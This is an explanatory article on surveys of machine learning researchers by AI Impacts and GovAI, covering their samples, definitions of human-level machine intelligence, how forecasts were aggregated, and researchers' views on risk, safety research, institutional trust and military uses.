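# Surveys of machine learning researchers on AI progress and governance by AI Impacts and GovAI

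## Who was asked, what they were asked, and how the answers were combined

Several surveys since 2016 have asked machine learning researchers when machines will be able to do everything people do for a living, whether that would be good or bad, and who should oversee the technology. AI Impacts, a research project that studies the effects of advanced AI, ran the first in 2016 with academics at Oxford and Yale, surveying researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. In 2019 a team from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and several American universities ran a similar survey that added questions on ethics and governance. AI Impacts has since repeated the 2016 survey three times.

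Three papers report findings from the first two rounds on forecasts, risk and governance. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reports the 2016 answers. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) covers the 2019 answers on trust, safety and military work, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) covers the 2019 forecasts. Remco Zwetsloot and colleagues used other answers from the 2019 survey for a paper on researchers' immigration preferences.

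The two teams overlapped. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the 2016 survey with Owain Evans and with Allan Dafoe and Baobao Zhang, who were both then at Yale. Dafoe and Zhang later co-wrote both 2019 papers. GovAI was then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Grace, Dafoe and Evans all held affiliations when the 2016 results first appeared as a preprint. The 2019 survey is therefore better read as a continuation of the 2016 survey than as an independent check on it.

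### The samples

The 2016 survey's population was everyone who had published at the 2015 NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML conferences. Grace and colleagues emailed 1,634 authors in May and June 2016, and 352 (21%) responded. The invitation offered payment but did not mention the topic, to avoid attracting only people with strong views on it. To keep the survey to about twelve minutes, the team gave each person a random subset of the questions, so most of the published figures are based on answers from far fewer than 352 people. For some of the 32 milestones (specific tasks, such as folding laundry), as few as 24 people answered.

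The 2019 team wrote to 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences, mostly in September and October 2019. A technical error had dropped some questions from part of the survey, so the team sent a corrected version in March 2020. Zhang and colleagues report 524 responses, of which they could use 296 for the forecasts. Of the 228 excluded, 214 had skipped the forecasting questions. Another 12 had given probabilities that failed to rise over time, which is impossible for the chance that something has happened by a given date, and two had typed unintelligible text instead of numbers.

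The team also contacted all 352 respondents from 2016 again. Of these, 84 replied, and 49 had given usable forecasts in both years that could be matched by person. These 49 are the only people in the 2019 data whose answers to the same question can be compared over time.

The forecasting paper gives the 2019 response rate as 20%, and the governance paper gives it as 17%. Both use 524 respondents, but the first divides by the 2,652 new contacts and the second by 3,030 people, a count that also includes those recontacted from 2016. (The 2,652 new contacts and 352 recontacted people add up to 3,004, which is 26 short of 3,030.) If 84 of the recontacted people also replied, one of the two rates must be slightly off. If the 524 are all new contacts, the overall rate is 608 out of 3,030, or 20%. If the 524 already include the 84, the rate among new contacts is 440 out of 2,652, or 17%. The response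 rate therefore depends more on whether the 524 include the 84 than on which denominator is used. Either way, about four in five of those invited did not take part, so it is unclear how well the answers represent the field.

The later surveys reused the 2016 questions with few changes. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 authors from the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and 738 responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the 2023 survey widened the pool to six publication venues and received 2,778 responses, from 15% of the working addresses. The survey was run again in 2024.

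### Three definitions of the finish line

Both teams abbreviate the event they asked about as HLMI, but the letters stand for two different things.

The 2016 survey defined *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The questionnaire told respondents to ignore anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, to consider what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt, and to assume that science would continue without a major setback. This definition was deliberately stricter than the one in an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which had asked about machines that could handle most professions as well as a typical person. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) explains the change partly by a fear that people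 had taken the older wording to mean something rather modest.

In 2019 the newly contacted researchers answered questions about *human-level machine intelligence*. This arrives when machines are "collectively able to perform almost all tasks" that matter to the economy (more than 90%), and do each one better than the median worker paid to do it in 2019. The tasks come from O*NET, a database of what current occupations involve. Jobs that law or custom reserves for humans again do not count. This target is easier to reach because nearly a tenth of the tasks can remain undone, machines only have to outperform the median worker of 2019, and they do not have to be cheap.

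A subset of the 2016 respondents received the third definition, *full automation of labor*. This is reached when all occupations are "fully automatable", meaning that machines could be built to do any job better and more cheaply than people.

Machines that did all office work but no plumbing would not count as high-level machine intelligence, because plumbing is a task. They would not count as full automation of labor either, because plumbing is an occupation, unless plumbing machines could be built but nobody had built them. Whether they counted as human-level machine intelligence would depend on what they could do outside the office. If plumbing were the only thing they could not do, they would easily pass the 90% threshold. If they could do only office work, they would almost certainly fall short, since current occupations also involve building, nursing and cooking. The definition does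 not settle whether a task that millions of people perform every day counts for more than one that a few hundred perform. The definitions also differ on cost. Machines that did every job superbly at ten times the human wage would satisfy the 2019 definition but neither of the others.

Respondents dated full automation of labor many decades later than high-level machine intelligence, though the two ought to arrive at nearly the same time. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can presumably do every occupation, and AI Impacts considers it logically impossible for full automation to come later. The surrounding questions and instructions did differ. Before dating full automation, people who got the labor version forecast when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and named an occupation they thought would be among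 the last to go. They also weren't told to assume that science continues undisturbed.

The change of definition in 2019 makes results harder to compare between years. A much earlier date in 2019 than in 2016 could have reflected a change in researchers' views or just the less demanding definition, and an unchanged date could hide a shift toward later dates. For this reason, AI Impacts considers much of the 2019 data not directly comparable with its own surveys. The 2019 team gave the panel of 49 the 2016 wording again, so their answers don't have this problem.

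The definition of reaching a milestone changed in a similar way. In the 2016 survey and the later AI Impacts surveys, a milestone counts as reached once one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it within a year if it chose to. In the 2019 survey, it counts once someone has achieved it and made it public. The 2019 definition makes it easier to check whether a forecast came true, but forecasts must also allow for the time before anyone chooses to attempt the milestone.

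### Two ways to ask for a date

A forecast of this kind is a curve showing the probability that the event has happened by any given time. Respondents couldn't be expected to draw one in a twelve-minute survey, so the teams asked each person for three points on it, and they asked in two ways.

The *fixed-years question* asks how likely it is that high-level machine intelligence will exist in 10 years, 20 years, and so on. The *fixed-probabilities question* asks in how many years the chance that it exists will reach 10%, 50%, and 90%. In 2016, a random half of respondents got each version. The fixed-years question produced later forecasts, although someone with a settled probability curve in mind would give points on the same curve in either format. The forecasting literature gave no clear guidance on which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues averaged over the two.

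The published accounts differ on how many years ahead the 2016 survey's fixed-year questions asked about. Grace and colleagues give 10, 25 and 50, while Zhang and colleagues give 10, 20 and 40. The questionnaire, AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* (ESPAI stands for Expert Survey on Progress in AI), has 10, 20 and 40 for high-level machine intelligence, and 10, 20 and 50 for the occupations and for full automation of labor. So Zhang and colleagues' 2022 paper is right about the question it describes, and 25 appears in neither set. AI Impacts calls the 40 a typo for 50, and Grace and colleagues kept it in the later surveys so that the answers would stay comparable. In 2019, the panel got 40 as its last year, but the newly contacted people got 50. Anyone reanalysing the data who enters a 30% chance within 40 years as a 30% chance within 50 would push that respondent's curve too far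 into the future.

The 2016 survey also included an indirect way to estimate a date, borrowed from the economist Robin Hanson. It asked people how long they had worked in their own area of AI and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If an area had covered a fifth of the distance in ten years, the rest would take another forty years at the same pace.

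### From three points to one curve

Each usable respondent leaves three pairs of a year and a probability. Both teams began by turning these into a smooth curve for each person. They used the gamma distribution, a flexible family whose cumulative curve starts at zero and rises towards one:

$$F(t)=\frac{1}{\Gamma(k)}\int_0^{t/\theta}x^{k-1}e^{-x}\,dx$$

Here $t$ is the number of years from the survey, the shape $k$ controls whether the probability starts climbing at once or only after a delay, and the scale $\theta$ stretches the curve along the time axis. Least squares fitting gives each person the $k$ and $\theta$ that minimize $\sum_i (p_i-F(t_i))^2$, the sum of the squared vertical distances between the curve and the three points $(t_i,p_i)$.

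The teams combined the individual forecasts differently. In 2016 Grace and colleagues averaged all respondents' probabilities for each future year. The year in which this average reaches 50% is not necessarily the year the median respondent would give for a 50% chance. AI Impacts has used the same method in its later surveys. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues took the median of all the shape parameters and, separately, the median of all the scale parameters, and drew a single gamma curve with those two values. The two medians can come from different people, so the curve need not match any respondent's forecast.

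In an invented example, three respondents all have curves of shape 1, which gives the simple formula $F(t)=1-2^{-t/m}$ for a person whose 50% point lies $m$ years away. Their values of $m$ are 10, 30 and 200 years.

| Curve | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 1.5 | 10 | 33 |
| Second respondent | 4.6 | 30 | 100 |
| Third respondent | 30 | 200 | 664 |
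| Average of the three curves | 3.4 | 31 | 348 |
| Curve with the median parameters | 4.6 | 30 | 100 |

The two methods give nearly the same 50% date, but the 90% date is 100 years away with the median and 348 with the average. After a century, the first two respondents are nearly certain that the event has happened, but the third gives it only a 29% chance, which lowers the average to 73%. The median does not depend on how late the third respondent's dates are. If that person's 50% date were 2,000 years away, the median curve would not change, but the average would reach 50% after about 36 years and 90% after about 3,470.

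Among the 27 panel members who got the fixed-probabilities question, the median 2016 answer for a 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 97 years, and the mean was over 11,000. Zhang and colleagues give the mean's sensitivity to outliers as one reason they switched from averaging to the median, along with evidence from other forecasting research that the median method is more accurate. The switch departed from their preregistered analysis plan, so they also ran the planned averaging. For the 2019 data, the two methods gave nearly the same year for a 50% chance, but the median curve rose more steeply.

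The choice of method also affects the early part of the curve. Averaging the 2016 answers gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence within nine years (by 2025) and a 50% chance within 45 years (by 2061). When Zhang and colleagues applied the median method to the same answers, the dates were 2032 and 2058. The change in method moved the 50% date by only three years, but it moved the 10% date by seven, which is a large difference for a date so close.

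Both methods also share a limitation of the gamma curve, which always approaches 100% eventually. The curve cannot represent a respondent's belief that there is a one-in-three chance machines will never reach the milestone, because it treats "never" as "very late". Zhang and colleagues suspect that this partly explains the steepness of their aggregate, and they advise caution about its far end. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues entered answers of "never" as 100,000,000 years. If a tenth of respondents answered "never" throughout, averaging would keep the aggregate below 90% for any date of practical interest, whereas their answers would barely affect the result under the median method.

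## Forecasts of human-level machine intelligence and how the wording changed them

From 2016 to 2022, the aggregate forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines would match or outperform people by around 2060. The 2023 forecast gave the same chance by 2047.

| Answers | Definition | How the team combined them | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | High-level | Average of all curves | 2061 |
| 2016, reanalysed | High-level | Median parameters | 2058 |
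| 2019, new respondents | Human-level | Median parameters | 2060 |
| Panel of 49, answers from 2016 | High-level | Median parameters | 2062 |
| Panel of 49, answers from 2019 | High-level | Median parameters | 2076 |
| 2022 | High-level | Average of all curves | 2060 |
| 2023 | High-level | Average of all curves | 2047 |

The dates for a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence are much earlier than those for a 50% chance. They were 2025 in the 2016 survey (only nine years ahead), 2029 in the 2022 survey, and 2027 in the 2023 survey.

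Zhang and colleagues interpret the 2016 and 2019 forecasts as a sign of stable opinion, because the same method gives dates of 2058 and 2060 and their tests found no significant difference between the two curves. But the 2019 definition was easier to meet, so people whose views had not changed should have given an earlier date. The panel members, who got the 2016 definition both times, put the event 46 years away in 2016 and 57 years away in 2019, which makes the date 14 years later. That shift is not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 49 people, so it is at most weak evidence that researchers were becoming more cautious. The panel also differed somewhat from the full 2016 sample. Only 14% of those who answered again had an undergraduate degree from Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not answer again, and researchers with Asian degrees tend to give earlier dates.

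The 13-year drop between 2022 and 2023 rests on much better evidence, with more than 1,700 people answering the 2023 question. Grace and colleagues tested the change among respondents who got the fixed-probabilities question and found it statistically significant (p = 0.0001). The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but researchers who had published in the original two gave answers very similar to everyone else's, so the wider pool probably does not explain the drop. ChatGPT and two well-publicised open letters on AI risk came out between the two surveys, but the surveys cannot separate their influence from that of technical progress.

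### The 2024 survey and expert opinion in 2026

AI Impacts appears not to have published the results of its 2024 survey. In October 2025, Grace described them as "coming soon" in *FAQ* (2025), a post about the survey's methods that was still the newest on the AI Impacts blog in May 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), an April 2026 review, also treats 2047 as the most recent forecast from a large expert survey. It adds that prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power now centre on the 2030s.

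For expert opinion in 2026, the closest substitute is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly questions AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the panel's eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The question concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

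- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

Panelists first gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it does. The median expert answered 80% and 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster answered 80% and 2047.

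The year 2050 therefore leaves out the one-in-five chance that the panel does not agree this century, unlike the 50% dates in the table. If we treat the medians as one person's forecast, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), in about 2057. Comparing 2050 with the 2023 survey's 2047 is also weak evidence of whether opinion has moved. The panel's definition is easier to meet because it ignores physical work, but a majority of the panel may take some time to agree that AGI has arrived, and the panel includes many people who do not do machine learning research.

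These forecasts may already be out of date. The same experts' median prediction was that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, the evaluation organisation METR reported 3.1 hours on this measure for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and concluded that AI experts had underestimated its pace, though by less than superforecasters.

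Some specialist forecasters now expect much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They place its arrival at roughly the point when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. This is the forecast of a handful of people at the AI Futures Project. It concerns one occupation, so it does not directly contradict a 2050 date for AGI, but anyone who expects automated research to speed up the rest of AI development would find it difficult to hold both views.

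### Fixed years against fixed probabilities

In 2023, the aggregate forecast reached a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence after 34 years among people who got the fixed-years question, and after 17 years among those who got the fixed-probabilities question. The same effect appeared in the earlier surveys. In Zhang and colleagues' regression on the 2019 answers, the fixed-probabilities format shortened timelines by 57%. A similar regression on the 2016 answers implies a reduction of about 29%.

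The question's format should not affect the forecast. A researcher who thinks high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance of existing within 40 years should answer "50%" when asked how likely it is within 40 years, and "40 years" when asked how long it will take to reach a 50% chance. The survey teams assigned the formats at random, so the two groups should also have held similar beliefs before they read the question.

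The two formats do sample different parts of the curve, which could in principle distort the fitted curves and create a spurious gap. The raw answers rule this out as the main cause. Tom Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data that AI Impacts published in December 2024, lists them before any curve fitting:

| Chance of high-level machine intelligence | Fixed probabilities: median answer | Fixed years: when the median answer is this high |
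|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 40 years |

At both points, the forecast wait is twice as long in the fixed-years format. The effect is just as clear for a single job, retail salesperson. In the fixed-years format, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could do the job by 2043. When the question used fixed probabilities, about 85% of respondents expected the chance to reach 50% in 2043 or earlier.

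Earlier surveys on human-level AI had fixed the probability and asked for the year, whereas psychologists who study forecasting had fixed the year and asked for the probability. Grace and colleagues found that the two formats produced different forecasts in their pilot studies and in every prediction question of the 2016 survey. Giving both formats equal weight is a reasonable hedge because there is no clear evidence on which is more accurate, but the combined forecast, which was 24 years in 2023, doesn't describe the answers of either group.

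The framing effect distorts comparisons between years less, provided that each survey uses the same mix of formats. The shift in 2023 was also large enough to be visible despite this effect, since even the fixed-years aggregate of 34 years was shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years from 2022.

### All tasks against all occupations

The gap between the two formats is small beside the gap between high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor. In 2016 the aggregate reached 50% after 45 years for high-level machine intelligence and after 122 years for full automation. The 2022 dates were 2060 and 2164, and the 2023 dates 2047 and 2116. Full automation has therefore come out between 69 and 104 years later each time. Spelled out, the argument that it cannot come later at all runs:

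1. An occupation is a set of tasks, or one complicated task.
2. Once high-level machine intelligence exists, machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
3. Machines can then do everything that any occupation involves, better and more cheaply.
4. If machines can do everything an occupation involves, they can do the occupation.
5. Full automation of labor requires only that, for each occupation, such machines could be built.

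Full automation therefore arrives no later than high-level machine intelligence. It might arrive somewhat earlier, since some tasks may belong to no occupation. Jobs like jury service cannot explain the difference between the forecasts, since both definitions exclude them. Slow adoption cannot explain it either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the question included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

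Respondents may have rejected the fourth step. They might think a surgeon does more than a list of separable tasks, because the surgeon also decides what needs doing and coordinates the parts. But the definition covers "every task", which, read broadly, includes deciding and coordinating. Grace and colleagues leave open that people see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the argument assumes.

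The question about full automation did not include the instruction to assume undisrupted science, so anyone who feared a war or a collapse of research funding had a reason to give a later date. This could explain part of the gap but hardly most of it. In Adamczewski's calculation, the 2023 aggregate for full automation reaches 20% in 2051, while the aggregate for high-level machine intelligence, which assumes undisrupted science, reaches 50% by 2047. If fear of disruption explained the whole difference, respondents would have to give science at most a 40% chance of avoiding a major setback over the next quarter-century or so (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). That seems far too pessimistic for researchers most of whom thought progress in their own area had been speeding up.

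The questions also came in a different order. Respondents were asked about full automation only after answering questions about four occupations and about a job they expected to be among the last automated. Those asked about high-level machine intelligence did not have to think of the hardest task first. If this explains the gap, the earlier date may be less reliable, because it would come from people who had not considered the difficult cases.

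The 2016 answers about AI researchers, one of the four occupations, suggest that naming a last job does not fully explain the delay. Respondents with North American undergraduate degrees expected the automation of AI research in 124 years, and those with Asian degrees expected it in 109. The same groups gave 74 and 30 years for high-level machine intelligence, which includes AI research. The delay therefore appeared before respondents reached the question about the last job. Respondents with Asian degrees even put full automation at 104 years, five years before the automation of AI research, though it cannot logically come first. The samples were small and the five-year difference may be noise, but the answers do not seem to come from coherent probability distributions.

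A cruder forecast can be projected from respondents' estimates of past progress in their own areas. In 2023, the median projection had those areas reaching human level in 19 years, which is closer to the 24 years from the direct question about high-level machine intelligence than to the 93 for full automation. This gives only limited support to the 24-year figure, because reaching human level in one area is easier than doing every task.

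### Where respondents had studied

In 2016, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia predicted high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, and those with degrees from North America predicted it in 74. The medians for China and the United States, the countries with the most respondents, were 28 and 76 years. Grace and colleagues used the location of a person's undergraduate university as a proxy for country of origin. Many graduates of Asian universities were by then studying or working elsewhere, so the gap does not measure a difference between laboratories in Asia and America.

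The gap remained in a regression that controlled for gender, citations, seniority and question format. In that regression, North American graduates expected a wait almost three times as long as Asian graduates did, with Europeans in between. Citations and seniority made no significant difference. North American and Asian graduates gave almost the same forecast for the automation of truck driving, about ten years away, but their forecasts for full automation of labor differed by 64 years.

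The gap appeared again in the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but the evidence from 2019 is weaker. Zhang and colleagues found that Asian graduates gave timelines 49% shorter than North American graduates did in a model that used only demographic variables. When they added features of the survey itself, question format was the only significant predictor. With fewer than 300 respondents, this result does not show that the regional gap had closed.

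### How much the analysis moves the date

Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 forecasts using different methods at each step, showing how much the headline date depends on the analysts' choices rather than the respondents' answers.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
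| Full automation of labor, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The published 50% date for full automation is 2116, six years later than in Adamczewski's version.)

Replacing the gamma curves with flexible curves that pass exactly through all three of each respondent's points barely changes the aggregate forecast, perhaps because most of the gamma fits were acceptable. Some were very bad, because a gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters and usually cannot pass through all three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, which the fitted curve turned into 99.98%. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor.

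Taking the median of the individual curves at each date, instead of their average, has a larger effect, mostly on small probabilities, which are reached later, and large ones, which are reached sooner. The difference is greatest for full automation, where opinion is polarised. For 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of respondents gives probabilities close to 0% and another gives probabilities close to 100%. The group near 0% holds the average down for centuries, so the original method does not reach 80% until 2843. Adamczewski prefers the median mainly for convenience and has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

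The 50% date moves from 2047 to 2073 almost entirely because Adamczewski pools the task and occupation questions. For either question alone, the new method gives nearly the same 50% date as the old one. Pooling gives the two sets of answers equal weight, on the grounds that they answer two wordings of one question. One objection is that 2073 is a compromise between two groups who disagree by about 70 years, and may represent neither. But Grace and colleagues already make a similar compromise when they combine fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, and Adamczewski argues that anyone who objects to pooling should report those separately too.

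Reporting the results separately also lets people quote only one of them. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for either event. Six gave only the date for high-level machine intelligence, and one also gave the later date for full automation.

Adamczewski's most confident proposal is to show how much respondents disagree, which does not change any forecast date. The narrow 95% band around the average in the published graphs measures how precisely the survey estimates that average, not how widely opinions vary. In the pooled analysis, the middle half of respondents gave between a 1% and a 60% chance of automation by 2048. Adamczewski therefore recommends quoting two points on the curve, 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, instead of a single year.

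## What researchers said about risk, trust and governance

The survey teams also asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. These ranged from "extremely good" (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). The answers therefore don't reflect any doubt about whether HLMI will ever exist.

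| Outcome | Median, 2016 | Median, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 20% |
| On balance good | 25% | 27% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 16% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 2% |

Each figure is the median answer for one outcome, so the columns do not add up to 100%. In 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts again found a median of 5% for the worst outcome.

Grace's statement that the median probability of "human extinction or similar" has always been at least 5% is correct for AI Impacts' own surveys, the only ones listed in its footnote. In 2019, the median was 2% among the 373 researchers who answered the five-outcome question for Zhang and colleagues.

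Most of the 2019 respondents were thinking of human-level machine intelligence, which may sound less dangerous than machines that beat people at everything. But the panel members, who got the 2016 definition, did not differ significantly from the rest in their overall outlook. Opinion may also have changed less than the drop in the median suggests. If most people answer in round numbers, a modest increase in answers of 1% or 2% can pull the median down from 5%. Zhang and colleagues also combined all five outcomes into one score, on which 0 is neutral and 1 is "on balance good". The average was 0.52 in 2016 and 0.59 in 2019, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

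A median of 5% for the worst outcome means that at least half of the respondents gave it a probability of 5% or more. It does not mean that one researcher in twenty expects a catastrophe, or that researchers agree on the figure. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that 42% of respondents gave the worst outcome less than 5%, while 38% gave it at least 10% and one in ten gave it at least 25%. The high answers pulled the mean up to 9%. In 2022 the mean was 14%, and 48% of respondents gave at least 10%, so answers shifted somewhat away from the worst outcome even though the median did not change.

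In 2023, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. The answers therefore don't divide researchers neatly into optimists and pessimists. Someone who puts 70% on good outcomes and 10% on extinction can be described in one headline as an optimist and in another as a researcher who fears human extinction.

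### Extinction, disempowerment and very small numbers

"Extremely bad" is vague, so since 2022 AI Impacts has also asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 each respondent got one of three versions of this question.

| Version of the question | Median | Mean | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
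| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |

Losing control of advanced AI is one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so the second version cannot be more probable than the first. Respondents still gave it a higher probability, as they had in 2022, perhaps because naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine. These probabilities, like the forecast dates, depend on how the question is worded.

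Summarizing the results as "a 5% chance of extinction" is misleading because the question also covered disempowerment. Grace concedes that the answers do not show how much of that probability was for literal extinction, and thinks there is some evidence that the share is low, because some respondents described other outcomes in their comments.

A more radical objection is that people write 5% when they mean something far smaller. It rests on an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023), in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Some first saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Estimates differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. A drop of six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

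Grace makes several replies:

- Someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0 or 1, not 5.
- If 5% really means less than 1%, it is hard to say what the many answers of 10% or 50% mean.
- The effect has appeared only once, as far as Grace knows, and the lower answers are not necessarily the more reliable ones.
- Respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities, although they had presumably had more chances to compare the risk with other rare events.

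The first two replies are a good answer to the idea that respondents rounded up a tiny number. They are a weaker answer to the possibility that many respondents had no settled number and picked one that looked small on a percentage scale. The last reply may also reflect a selection effect, because people who already consider a risk large have more reason to think about it.

Other critics doubt that such numbers are worth collecting. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* questions whether guesses about such a distant future have any value. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable but argues that they still refute the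 common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. That seems right, because the surveys are good evidence that many researchers do not dismiss the risk, even though they are poor evidence of how large it is.

### Support for safety research

In 2016, 48% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, according to Grace and colleagues. (The detailed table has 35% for "more" and 12% for "much more". These add up to 47%, and the difference is presumably due to rounding.) The share was 68% in 2019 and 70% in 2023.

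The 2019 figure isn't directly comparable because the definition of safety research changed. In 2016 it meant work aimed primarily at minimizing risks rather than improving capabilities, with examples including long-term existential risk and public policy. In 2019 it meant making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. That covers much ordinary machine learning research, which a respondent could support without any interest in existential risk. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the new definition may explain the increase.

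The 2023 survey largely rules out a broader definition as the cause of the 22-percentage-point rise between 2016 and 2023. Grace and colleagues gave some respondents the 2016 definition and others a version with one extra example, about reducing bias in AI models, and found no significant difference between the two groups (p = 0.56). Most of the rise had happened by the 2022 survey, before the release of ChatGPT, but how much had happened by 2019 remains unclear.

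Respondents in 2016 and 2023 read a summary of computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable AI system may deliver exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. The share who placed this problem in the top two categories of importance rose from 39% to 54%, and the share who considered it harder than other problems in AI rose from 33% to 57%. In both years, however, most respondents did not think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems in the field.

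Researchers supported safety research but were divided on whether AI progress should slow down. When asked in 2023 what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% of respondents chose a slower pace, 27% the current pace and 38% a faster pace.

### Whom researchers trusted in 2019

The 2019 team asked respondents to suppose that various organizations could strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI. Respondents then rated how much they trusted each one to act in the public's best interests, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Each person rated five randomly chosen organizations, so most averages are based on 100 to 130 answers. The figures for the public come from a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults.

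| Organization | Researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific organizations | 2.12 | 1.35 |
| An intergovernmental research body similar to CERN | 2.08 | 1.30 |
| European Union | 1.98 | – |
| United Nations | 1.74 | 1.06 |
| OpenAI | 1.50 | – |
| Microsoft | 1.43 | 1.26 |
| DeepMind | 1.37 | – |
| Google | 1.35 | 1.20 |
| Apple | 1.05 | 1.19 |
| US government | 0.94 | 1.05 |
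| Amazon | 0.88 | 1.22 |
| US military | 0.73 | 1.56 |
| Tencent | 0.69 | – |
| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Alibaba | 0.57 | – |
| Baidu | 0.50 | – |
| Chinese government | 0.38 | – |

(The researchers' figure for the US military comes from only 56 people, all doing research in the United States.)

Researchers put most trust in scientific and international bodies, which, as Zhang and colleagues remark, had little part in running AI development. Researchers disagreed most with the American public about the US military, which the public trusted about as much as it trusted university researchers. However, the surveys were worded differently. The public rated the military on *developing* AI and the UN on *managing* it, while the researchers' question covered both. The 0.83-point gap over the military is probably too large for wording alone to explain, but smaller differences in the table may not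 mean much.

Researchers' trust in technology companies varied with where they had studied. Those with American undergraduate degrees trusted Western companies 0.71 points more than Chinese ones, while for those with Chinese degrees the difference was 0.27. Researchers with Chinese degrees rated both kinds of company higher than those with American degrees did.

Researchers also rated how important it was for companies and governments to manage 13 issues carefully over the next decade, again from 0 to 3. They rated bias in criminal justice, the safety of autonomous vehicles and critical failures of AI systems highest, all at nearly 2.6. They gave the risks of US–China competition only 1.77, far below every other issue, while the American public gave them 2.52. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some researchers may have considered the risks real but doubted that careful management by companies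 and governments would reduce them. Nationality may also play a part, since researchers educated in Europe gave an average of 1.59 and those educated in China 2.26, though the latter average comes from only 17 people.

### Military work and publication

Researchers objected to some kinds of military work but not others. The 2019 team asked them whether they supported or opposed colleagues in their country working on three military applications.

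| Application | Strongly oppose | Somewhat oppose | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 58% | 16% | 8% |
| Surveillance for intelligence agencies | 20% | 21% | 29% |
| Military logistics | 6% | 8% | 44% |

The team defined autonomous weapons as systems that can target and fire on their own once a human has activated them. Researchers who opposed an application then chose what they would do if their own organization decided to work on it. Among opponents of the weapons, 75% said they would avoid the project, 61% would sign a petition and 42% would resign or threaten to. These groups were 55%, 45% and 31% of everyone asked about the weapons.

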